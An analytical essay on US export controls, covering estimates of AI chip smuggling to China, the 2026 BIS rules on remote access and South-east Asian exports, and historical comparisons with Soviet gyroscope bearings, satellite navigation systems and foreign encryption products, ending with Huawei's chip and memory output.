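Nobody has a direct count of smuggled AI chips, and the published estimates differ widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It uses a probabilistic model, which assigns a range to each uncertain quantity and combines the ranges. The main evidence is reporting on how many sellers were active and how much they sold. Journalists find the sellers who are willing to talk, who may exaggerate their stock or offer the same chips as their rivals, and miss those who sell quietly. The first problem raises the estimate and the second lowers it, which is why the range is so wide.

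Epoch AI, a research institute, instead adds up individual allegations. The alleged total reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is a quarter of the computing power China had legally imported or made itself, or a fifth of China's total if all the chips arrived. Epoch calls the figure "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not tested most of the allegations and the count omits smuggling that nobody has noticed. Epoch also estimates the volume of resale, partly from earlier CNAS work, so agreement between the two organisations' estimates would be weaker evidence than it looks.

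Trade statistics offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would cover about 100,000 chips. But the figures include servers of all kinds, and two countries' records of the same trade seldom match.

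The highest estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They mainly compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number installed in known data centres outside China, and support this with trade data. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of this gap doesn't indicate smuggling, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a legal server that passes through Malaysia also adds to the gap. Prices are better evidence, since the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server.

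By a rough calculation, the public data can support about a quarter of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, enough to buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server holds eight chips and draws 14 kilowatts, that is 220,000 chips drawing about 385 megawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, which outsiders can't check. The number of chips is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million, which allows one kilowatt per chip. At 14 kilowatts for eight chips, the figure would be about 860,000.

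The finished models may also contain evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Chinese models. Such traces can show which chip a developer used, but not whether it was in Shenzhen or in Johor, where renting it was legal.

### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because a company that provides computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider was also not the exporter of any results that a foreign customer took home, and it did not have to ask for the customer's nationality. The main exception was for providers who knew the work would directly help make missiles or chemical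 or biological weapons.

The rules for fast computers had earlier limited remote use. One licence exception barred citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using an exported machine, even over a network. In the same letter, BIS decided that this restriction was impractical for clouds, which spread each job over many machines. In 2014 it took a similar view of customers who use software on a provider's server without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

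This was a reasonable reading of a law about moving goods, and in 2009 little depended on it. By 2025 a Chinese company that could not legally import H100s could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's new rule still does not treat renting out remote access to chips as an export. It requires a licence for the chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. An exporter who is aware of a high probability of this also counts as knowing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that officials will decide applications case by case.

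The limit is 12,000,000 combined TPP, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or 95 eight-chip servers. For the best chip on sale in the United States in 2025, at about 56,000 TPP, it is 214 chips. An allotment this size is small for a company training leading models but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. A customer with 760 H100s could do that much computing in about five months.

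The limit applies to a single data centre or several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't split a large cluster between two buildings and treat each separately. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training one large model but much less so for running finished ones.

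The rule also applies after the chips are first sold. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, it must then get a licence. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

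BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The same chips can also train language models, so someone has to check how they are used. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said a cloud provider could not see what its customers were running, but under the exemption providers must now do due diligence and report on it.

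To curb smuggling, the second part of the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. BIS can add countries to the list and has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

The effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for data centres there. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that smugglers began to look for supplies in Europe. A list of risky countries will always lag somewhat behind the smugglers, because officials need evidence before they add a country. Nanos and colleagues also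 note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Senators had asked the Commerce Department to deal with such subsidiaries a week before the rule took effect.

### Finding a chip after it ships

BIS has few people to look for missing chips. Its whole budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, while Megaspeed alone spent about 24 times as much on Nvidia servers. A single officer covered South-east Asia and Australia. The Commerce Department says its export penalties have since risen to eighteen times their level under the Biden administration. CSIS recommends hiring more investigators and stationing officers in the countries that smuggled chips pass through. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, another CSIS study, proposes certifying chip distributors and allowing only approved shipping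 companies to carry the chips, with digital documents that are harder to forge.

Another idea is to verify the chip's location. A trusted server in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

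CSIS reports the objection that operators could fool such a check with proxies or artificial delays. That would work against a check based on internet addresses, but it does not work well against one based on timing, because every relay or delay makes the chip look farther away. To fool a timing check, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another machine near the server, which is difficult, though a government might manage it.

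Other objections to location checks are stronger. Many data centres have no connection to the internet, and owners keep spare chips switched off, so a missing reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, and a chip in Singapore could be working for an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Cost is a minor problem. CSIS estimates that the software would cost under $1 million, and a network of 100 to 500 servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

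The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks within 180 days of becoming law and have the government study stronger measures. It was still a bill when CSIS analysed it later that year. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes no requirement for location checks. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building monitoring software for data-centre operators, but operators can choose whether to install it, and smugglers have no reason to. Location tracking has already caused trouble for Nvidia in China, where regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

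### What is easiest to hide

| | Ten gyroscopes | 760 H100s | Large data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in a suitcase | 95 servers, about 12 tonnes | Several large buildings |
| Power | Tens of watts | About 1 megawatt | 100 megawatts or more |
| Signs that outsiders can see | Almost none | Orders, shipments, some electricity use | Power lines, cooling equipment, satellite images |
| Hardest thing to find out | Where they are | Where they are | Who is using it |

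A missile guidance unit needs three gyroscopes, one for each axis, so ten gyroscopes are enough for three units. A smuggler can therefore do real damage with a single suitcase, and officials can hope to catch the sale but not the use. An AI chip is just as easy to carry but has little military value by itself. Anyone who wants thousands must place large orders and find megawatts of power, which gives officials figures to compare, as the OBON case showed. Those checks are much weaker once the chips are in China, where US officials can't inspect freely and 1.5 gigawatts is a modest part of a very large data-centre industry.

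A data centre in Malaysia is the easiest of the three to find, and its owner may be willing to show it to visitors. But an inspector can count every chip in the building without learning who is using them. To find out, BIS depends on the operator's customer records and on tracing who owns each customer, so a front company can get around the remote-access rule much as Lion Photonics Canada was meant to get around the licence.

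## How other countries built their own navigation and encryption

A country that cannot buy a controlled item, or smuggle enough of it, can try to make its own. Russia, Europe and China each run a satellite navigation system like GPS. Soviet and Chinese engineers learned to guide missiles accurately, and programmers in dozens of countries have written strong encryption. Most of these cases do not fit either of the usual explanations well. Opponents of export controls often say the controls provoked this work, while supporters often blame a single careless sale.

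### What a buyer can learn from an import

Licensing officials mainly consider what an item can do and who will use it. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, Gustafson (1981) thought that the buyer's abilities matter more in the long run, because an import has lasting effects only if the buyer can absorb it. That means making it work, spreading it beyond one or two showcase plants, and building on it to produce new advances. A factory that only learns to run an imported machine will have to import the next one too.

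Gustafson found that buying complete chemical plants from the West did little to improve the Soviet Union's ability to design new ones. Some Western experts estimated that each rouble of imported equipment required about five roubles of supporting investment. The imports may even have done harm by removing the pressure to fix deeper problems, such as managers having nothing to gain from trying new methods. Soviet engineers learned quickly from foreign work in welding and heavy electrical equipment, where they were already skilled. They learned most by working alongside foreign engineers. While building a foundry for its KamAZ lorry works, the Soviet Union kept a large, rotating group of its best engineers at the Pullman Corporation in the United States.

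By this argument, controls matter most in industries where the buyer is already strong, which in the Soviet case were mainly military. But a strong buyer learns fast and usually has other suppliers, so Gustafson expected controls there to be only "a limited holding action". The Soviet Union bought $183 million of American high technology in 1979, about a tenth of what it bought from West Germany, France and Japan together. In weak industries, he thought, Soviet management did more to stop foreign technology from spreading than any Western embargo could.

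Gustafson did not want officials to decide licences by guessing how much each Soviet factory could learn, because nobody knew enough to do that. Much of the evidence came from Soviet newspapers, which printed frank complaints about industry but also boasts. The idea that factories differed in how much they could learn is more useful for explaining afterwards why some imports led to a domestic industry and others did not.

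### The ball-bearing grinders

The rotor of a traditional gyroscope spins on tiny ball bearings, and uneven bearings make it drift. A rotor might weigh 100 grams, measure 4 centimetres across and spin 24,000 times a minute. If a flaw in the bearings lets it slip 0.00001 millimetres along its axle, gravity pulls on the off-centre rotor and the gyroscope drifts by about 0.04 degrees per hour. In a missile accelerating at 5 g, the drift is five times larger.

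In August 1972 the Commerce Department allowed the Bryant Grinder Corporation of Vermont to sell the Soviet Union 168 machines for grinding such bearings. Within a year the Soviet Union began testing missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and it deployed the first in 1974. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how the Soviet missile programme of that decade made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable. The grinders became a popular explanation for it. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, claimed in 1976 that the Soviet Union could not have put the new missiles into production without the grinders.

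The dates are strong evidence against this claim. Engineers have to settle a guidance system's design well before its first test flight, and in those few months the Soviet Union would have had to receive the grinders, install them, make the bearings and build gyroscopes around them. According to Gustafson, the intelligence agencies' official view by 1981 was that the machines had arrived too late to fill a crucial gap. Soviet factories also already had similar grinders from other countries. Bryant's grinders were no longer the best on the market, and some American companies had switched to a Japanese make.

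Edwin Speaker, a Defense Intelligence Agency official, told Congress that Soviet missiles had flown with reasonably good gyroscopes before the grinder sale. A factory without good grinders could still get good bearings by making a large number and throwing most of them away. Speaker said that American manufacturers did this too, rejecting about nine sets in ten. But the method is expensive when a country wants hundreds of missiles, and Speaker thought the bearings for one Soviet missile type alone would take up a fairly large national industry. The grinders may therefore have helped Soviet factories produce more bearings, or waste fewer, without making any missile more accurate.

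Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed many American guidance engineers for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), was also sceptical of the story. He argues more broadly that accuracy came from institutions that decided they wanted it and then spent decades refining whole guidance systems, so a single purchased component could not account for it. A purchase could still save such an institution time.

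Later events in Leningrad support this view. The Ilyich machine-tool factory had tried and failed to build high-precision grinders in the late 1950s. According to a Soviet newspaper, Bryant's president toured the factory around 1970 and said Soviet engineers would gain nothing even if he gave them drawings of all his machines. The Soviet Union was then spending tens of millions of dollars a year on imported precision machine tools, and its officials disliked depending on a company that might stop selling for political reasons. In 1971 they decided to try building the grinders again.

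In about 1974 a government commission tested six grinders side by side at the factory: two from Bryant, two exact copies of Bryant's and two of Soviet design. All six passed. By the end of 1976 workers had built ten of the Soviet machines, largely by hand. The factory had made 53 by 1977, and output reached 209 in 1978 and 234 in 1979. Soviet engineers claimed tolerances of two ten-thousandths of a millimetre, closer than Western machines achieved, and the Soviet Union stopped importing grinders. No outsider checked these claims.

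Soviet engineers used the imported machines as models to copy and as a standard for testing their own. They could do so only because the government funded the project, relieved the factory of other work and made research institutes cooperate with it. The same factory had made no progress a decade earlier without that support. American export controls do not seem to have prompted the decision to support the project, since Soviet leaders made it when trade with the United States was about to expand. A refusal to export the machines in 1972 might have delayed some deliveries, but the Soviet Union could have bought them elsewhere, and it was about seven years from making its own in quantity.

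### Missile guidance in China

Both Soviet and Chinese missile guidance began with foreign designs. Soviet engineers started from captured German V-2 rockets. German specialists helped them, but most had left by 1953. In 1961 the Soviet Union deployed the R-16, an intercontinental missile that relied entirely on inertial guidance and typically missed by 2.7 kilometres. China received a licence in 1957 to produce the R-2, a Soviet missile developed from the V-2. Soviet advisers left in 1960 after the two governments quarrelled, and Chinese institutes continued the work.

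Chinese institutes kept learning from abroad when they could. Gormley, Erickson and Yuan (2014), in *A Low-Visibility Force Multiplier*, a study for the US National Defense University, found that China's two land-attack cruise missiles both benefited from ample foreign technical help, mainly Soviet and Russian. The YJ-63 has a range of 200 kilometres and uses inertial navigation, with a camera for the final approach. The DH-10 has a range of more than 1,500 kilometres and combines inertial guidance with GPS. China also bought supersonic anti-ship missiles from Russia and radar-hunting drones from Israel, while developing its own family of anti-ship missiles.

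American controls were therefore only one influence on Chinese missile guidance, and perhaps a small one, since Russia was willing to help with whole missiles. The controls had some effect on components. As late as 2000, the president of a Beijing company was trying to get fibre-optic gyroscopes from Massachusetts through Canada, which suggests that Chinese makers could not yet supply equally good ones at a reasonable price.

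Since then Chinese research on the subject has grown enormously. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranks China first in inertial navigation, based on each country's share of the most-cited papers. The ranking is good evidence that China can absorb foreign advances, as Gustafson would have put it, and produce its own. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because laboratories do not publish their best military work and a country can produce much-cited papers while its factories still struggle to make the devices in quantity.

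### Why satellite signals make cheap gyroscopes good enough

Gormley and colleagues credit the DH-10 missile with an accuracy of 10 metres, which shows how much satellite signals can help a missile. At about 250 metres per second, it takes 100 minutes to fly 1,500 kilometres. To be that accurate at that distance without satellite signals, its gyroscopes would need a bias of about 0.00005 degree per hour, ten thousand times lower than the 0.5 degree per hour at which American licensing begins.

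A satellite receiver's position may be wrong by 10 metres from one moment to the next, but the error does not build up, whereas a gyroscope's error is tiny at first and then grows without limit. The missile's computer keeps comparing the positions from the two instruments. If they slowly drift apart, it works out which instrument error would produce that pattern and subtracts it from later readings. Engineers usually do this with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to whichever source is likely to be more accurate at that moment.

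Suppose a gyroscope has a bias of 1 degree per hour, which makes it too inaccurate to need a licence as an ordinary gyroscope. The bias puts the computer's estimate of which way is down slightly off, so a little of gravity is counted as sideways acceleration. The resulting position error grows with the cube of time, to about 2 metres after one minute, 14 after two and more than 200 after five. Comparison with a satellite receiver accurate to 10 metres reveals the error in about two minutes, or in less than one if the gyroscope is ten times worse. The computer can then correct for the bias for the rest of the flight, as long as the bias stays fairly steady.

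Jamming makes the gyroscope's quality matter again. If the computer's correction still leaves a bias of 1 degree per hour, a missile that loses the satellite signal to jamming 20 kilometres from its target, with 80 seconds left to fly, picks up about 4 metres of error from the gyroscope alone. If it loses the signal 100 kilometres out, with 400 seconds left, that error is about 500 metres.

A missile can also find its position without satellites. It can measure the height of the ground below with a radar altimeter and match the readings to a stored map, or compare a camera's view of the target area with a stored picture. Gormley and colleagues think the DH-10 may do both. Both methods need detailed maps or pictures of a foreign country, prepared in advance, whereas a satellite receiver costs little and works almost anywhere.

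Once GPS was available, a country no longer needed first-rate gyroscopes to build accurate cruise missiles, so the limits on gyroscopes became much less effective. But the United States owned the satellites and could make the civilian signal less accurate or jam it near a battlefield. Gormley and colleagues write that China built its own satellite system, BeiDou, partly to end its missiles' reliance on GPS.

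### GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou

| | GLONASS (Soviet Union, then Russia) | Galileo (European Union) | BeiDou (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 1976 | 1999 | 1986 |
| First satellite | 1982 | 2005 (test model) | 2000 |
| Worldwide service | 1995, lost soon after, restored in 2011 | 2016 (initial service) | 2020 |
| Approximate cost | $4.7 billion for the rebuilding of 2001–2011 | More than €10 billion to 2020, including a separate correction service | $8 billion for the expansion from regional to worldwide service |
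| Main outside help | Western electronics in later satellites | Little needed; many member states took part | Swiss atomic clocks |

The Soviet Union began GLONASS three years after the United States began GPS. Like the American military, its navy and air force wanted accurate positions anywhere on Earth, and they were not going to rely on an American system. Export controls had little to do with the decision. Russia inherited the unfinished system when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. GLONASS had 24 satellites in orbit by the end of 1995, 19 years after work began, compared with 22 years for GPS.

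Russia could not afford to keep its full set of navigation satellites in orbit. Each satellite lasted only about three years, so Russia had to launch roughly eight a year to replace those that failed. In the economic collapse of the 1990s it launched far fewer, and by 2001 only about half a dozen satellites were working. Russia restored the full system in 2011 with a new model designed to last seven years, which cut the number of satellites it had to launch each year by more than half. The later satellites used many Western electronic parts. When the United States and the European Union restricted sales of such parts after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia had to redesign its next model, which delayed it.

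The European Union built Galileo even though it could easily buy GPS receivers and the United States was its ally. When the European Commission proposed the system in 1999, it argued that Europe's transport, banking and power networks should not depend on a signal that a foreign military controlled, and that European companies should get a share of the market. In May 2000 Washington turned off the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, which gave civilians most of the accuracy they wanted for free, but the Europeans went ahead. In 2001 the Pentagon lobbied European defence ministers against the project, partly because it feared that Galileo's signals would interfere with the American military's. The two sides settled the interference question in 2004. Funding was a bigger problem, because the private investors who were supposed to pay for most of the satellites could not agree on terms,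 and the Union took over the whole bill in 2007.

RAND warned Washington in 1995 that other governments would build their own navigation systems if they could not rely on GPS. Europe built Galileo even though GPS had become more accurate, because the United States could still take that accuracy away.

BeiDou 1, which began operating in 2003, used two satellites that stayed above fixed points on the equator. A control centre on the ground sent a signal to the user's device by satellite, the device replied through both satellites, and the centre timed the replies to work out two distances. It combined these with a map of ground heights to calculate the user's position, which it sent back to the device. The system was accurate to 20 metres and could carry text messages of up to 120 characters. It suited fishing boats and border patrols, but a missile or warship that transmits to find its position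 also reveals it. BeiDou 2 switched to the GPS method, in which receivers do not need to transmit.

Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014), in *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*, blame Beidou's long delays mostly on money. In the 1980s and 1990s the programme competed with human spaceflight for funds, and some Chinese leaders saw no point in paying for something that GPS provided free. Senior scientists and officers had to lobby to keep it going. Leaders funded it once the economy had grown and they saw a commercial market in satellite navigation. Beidou took 34 years from start to worldwide service, 12 years longer than GPS, even though Chinese engineers could study a working example.

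Outside help mattered most for the satellites' clocks, because any clock error becomes an error in the measured distance. The first BeiDou 2 satellite reportedly carried only Chinese clocks and had timing problems. Later ones carried Chinese rubidium clocks with backups from the Swiss company SpectraTime, which also supplied Galileo. By 2014 the Chinese clocks matched those on older GPS satellites but not the newest. American rules could not stop a Swiss company from selling its own product, and the purchase gave Chinese engineers a backup and a standard to aim at, much as the Bryant machines had done in Leningrad. Pollpeter and colleagues found no evidence that the Chinese had tried to copy the Swiss clocks, though they could not rule it out.

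China absorbed receiver technology more slowly. In 2013 the Chinese company UniStrong bought the product lines and patents of Hemisphere GPS, an American maker of high-precision receivers. Yet Chinese receivers still cost more than imports and performed worse. GPS had 95 per cent of the Chinese market in 2010, and BeiDou had 120,000 users in 2012, 15 per cent of the number its designers had planned for. Army patrols used BeiDou for messages but apparently went back to GPS when they needed precise positions. It is easier for a government to order satellites than to make customers prefer an inferior product. Receiver makers have since solved much of this problem by building chips that use several satellite systems at once.

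Customers of American AI models saw the risk of depending on them in June 2026, when Washington told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think that most states can only partly solve this problem by building their own models, because the cost of the leading ones grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. Navigation was easier in this respect because a signal accurate to 10 metres was as useful in 2020 as in 1995, so a country that took three decades to produce one could still benefit from it.

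### Did the United States switch off GPS in 1996?

Many accounts of BeiDou begin in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports a retired senior Chinese officer's claim that the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the second and third. The officer said that the United States had caused this by cutting off GPS, and that the episode led China to build its own system. The South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* repeated the now popular story 25 years after the event.

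The BeiDou programme began before the crisis. Pollpeter and colleagues' count of 34 years puts its start in 1986, and Chinese official histories say that work on building BeiDou 1 began in 1994. The evidence for the incident is one unnamed officer's account, given more than a decade later. The report also attributes the crisis to a proposal by Taiwan's president for "state-to-state" relations, which he did not make until 1999.

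The claim that GPS interference caused the missile loss is also technically doubtful. The United States could degrade the civilian signal from the satellites, but each satellite serves about a third of the Earth's surface at once, so ships, aircraft and surveying stations across Asia would have seen the same disturbance. Nobody has produced a record of one. A jammer on a ship or aircraft would have had only a local effect and left no such record, so jamming remains possible. But a short-range ballistic missile of that period steered mainly by its own instruments, and without GPS it would probably have landed some hundreds of metres off target. Losing track of a missile sounds more like a failure of the radars or radio links that followed it.

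The story may still be right about the effect on Chinese opinion. Officers had reason to fear losing GPS in a war over Taiwan whether or not they had already lost it once, and Chan reports that they said so on various occasions. The United States also sent two aircraft carriers to the area that month, a much better documented shock. According to the foreword to Gormley and colleagues' study, China's work on weapons to keep outside powers away from Taiwan grew out of the lessons of that deployment. At most, the events of 1996 strengthened the case for a programme that already existed. The big increase in funding came years later, when China could afford it.

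### Foreign encryption products

Encryption was the easiest of these technologies for other countries to reproduce. The US government had published its 56-bit standard cipher, DES, in 1977, and other ciphers appeared in academic journals. A competent programmer with an ordinary computer could turn a published description into a working product, without the bearing factories or launch sites that navigation systems needed.

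Two surveys tried to measure the result. In the first, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University updated a list of foreign products that a security company had started in 1993. They found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries, led by Britain and Germany. That was 149 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used a cipher the team considered strong, such as triple DES, which encrypts each message three times, or the Swiss design IDEA. The team judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

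The second survey, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar's *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), came out of a later argument about whether the United States should force companies to build in access for the police. Schneier, a security expert, asked readers of his blog and newsletter to help complete the list, which reached 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany. About 44 per cent of the foreign products were free, and about a third were open source, so anyone could read and copy the code. The two teams collected and defined products in different ways, so the fall from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean that the industry had shrunk.

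Counting products shows that a determined buyer, such as a foreign army or a criminal gang, could find strong encryption abroad, but not how many people used it. In 1999 most web users had an American browser, and the survey counted a German program with a few hundred customers the same as it would have counted one from Microsoft. The intelligence agencies may have gained a good deal from weak encryption in popular products even while hundreds of stronger ones were on sale.

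Many of these products would have existed without the controls, because banks and governments everywhere wanted encryption and had local suppliers. But the controls gave foreign makers an advantage in selling abroad, since they could offer long keys when American competitors could not. The clearest case is SSLeay, which two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, released in 1995, the year Netscape published the first public version of its protocol for secure web connections. It was free, used full-length keys and was written outside American jurisdiction, so developers around the world could build on it without an American licence. In 1998 other volunteers turned it into OpenSSL, which became one of the most widely used encryption libraries on the internet.

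This was complete absorption by Gustafson's test, because two people took a published American protocol, made it work, and gave others the means to spread and improve it. Their library also supported the weak export ciphers, and in 2015 the FREAK researchers found that attackers could trick libraries including OpenSSL into accepting an export-grade key.

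## Chinese AI chips and models under the controls

Two programmers could write a strong encryption library from a published American standard, but to replace Nvidia, China needs chip designers, factories, memory makers and suppliers of very precise machines. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China at several stages of this supply chain. Chinese companies supplied more than half of the AI chips sold in China by mid-2026, though Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to Li (2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, produces only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Even so, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

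### Designing and making the processor

Huawei's 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia in the performance of individual chips, because the H100 went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations as the 950.

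The 950 is also weaker than Huawei's 2025 model, the 910C, which had about 80 per cent of an H100's peak speed. But a teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and processors from TSMC that Huawei had obtained through a front company. Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, for the 950.

SMIC's main handicap is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly 0.3 times the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, so they can print lines of about 12 nanometres. Older machines use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. China cannot buy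 EUV machines, so SMIC prints its finest layers in several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030.

Defects add to the problem because they spoil large chips more often than small ones. If they fall at random, the share of working chips is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the chip's area in square millimetres. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of the chips work for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, but only 12 per cent would work for a processor of 800 square millimetres at the same defect rate.

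Huawei seems to have designed the 950 around this. The 910C has two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, about 18 per cent of the larger ones would work and 35 per cent of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get twice as much usable silicon from each wafer. But the smaller processors also make the chip slower.

### Memory

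High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than processors do. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had anticipated the rule and stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks. Each 910C uses 128 gigabytes, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce HBM.

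Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output shows how the company is stretching its supply. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's totals and the speed of each chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
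| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but slower memory, and Huawei designed it to read a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. The 950DT has faster memory for writing the answer, where memory speed matters most. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), SemiAnalysis forecast that the HBM shortage would cut Ascend production from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026, unless smuggling or CXMT filled the gap. That forecast has turned out too low, partly because Huawei also found a way to sell chips that don't need HBM.

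About 43 per cent of Huawei's 2026 computing power still depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rest, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, is the best available measure of what China can make on its own.

Analysts disagree about how far China trails in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one generation behind and expects the next generation from CXMT in 2027, while Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Quality matters less than quantity, because CXMT will need years to build enough capacity even if its product is good.

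### Output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are just under 4 per cent of that, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's range. The smuggling figures in the estimate are especially uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

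Sales figures offer a partial check on Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia sold 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, as China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports. Huawei shipped 572,000, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), so it would have to ship about 928,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That is possible, because the 950DT was due only late in the year, but Epoch AI's figure looks a little high.

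H200s alone are unlikely to explain IDC's Nvidia figure, because US officials said only a "very small quantity" had reached China by July. The other chips were probably a mix of weaker cards, older stock and unlicensed imports. IDC counts chips, not computing power, so a small card for running trained models counts the same as an H200.

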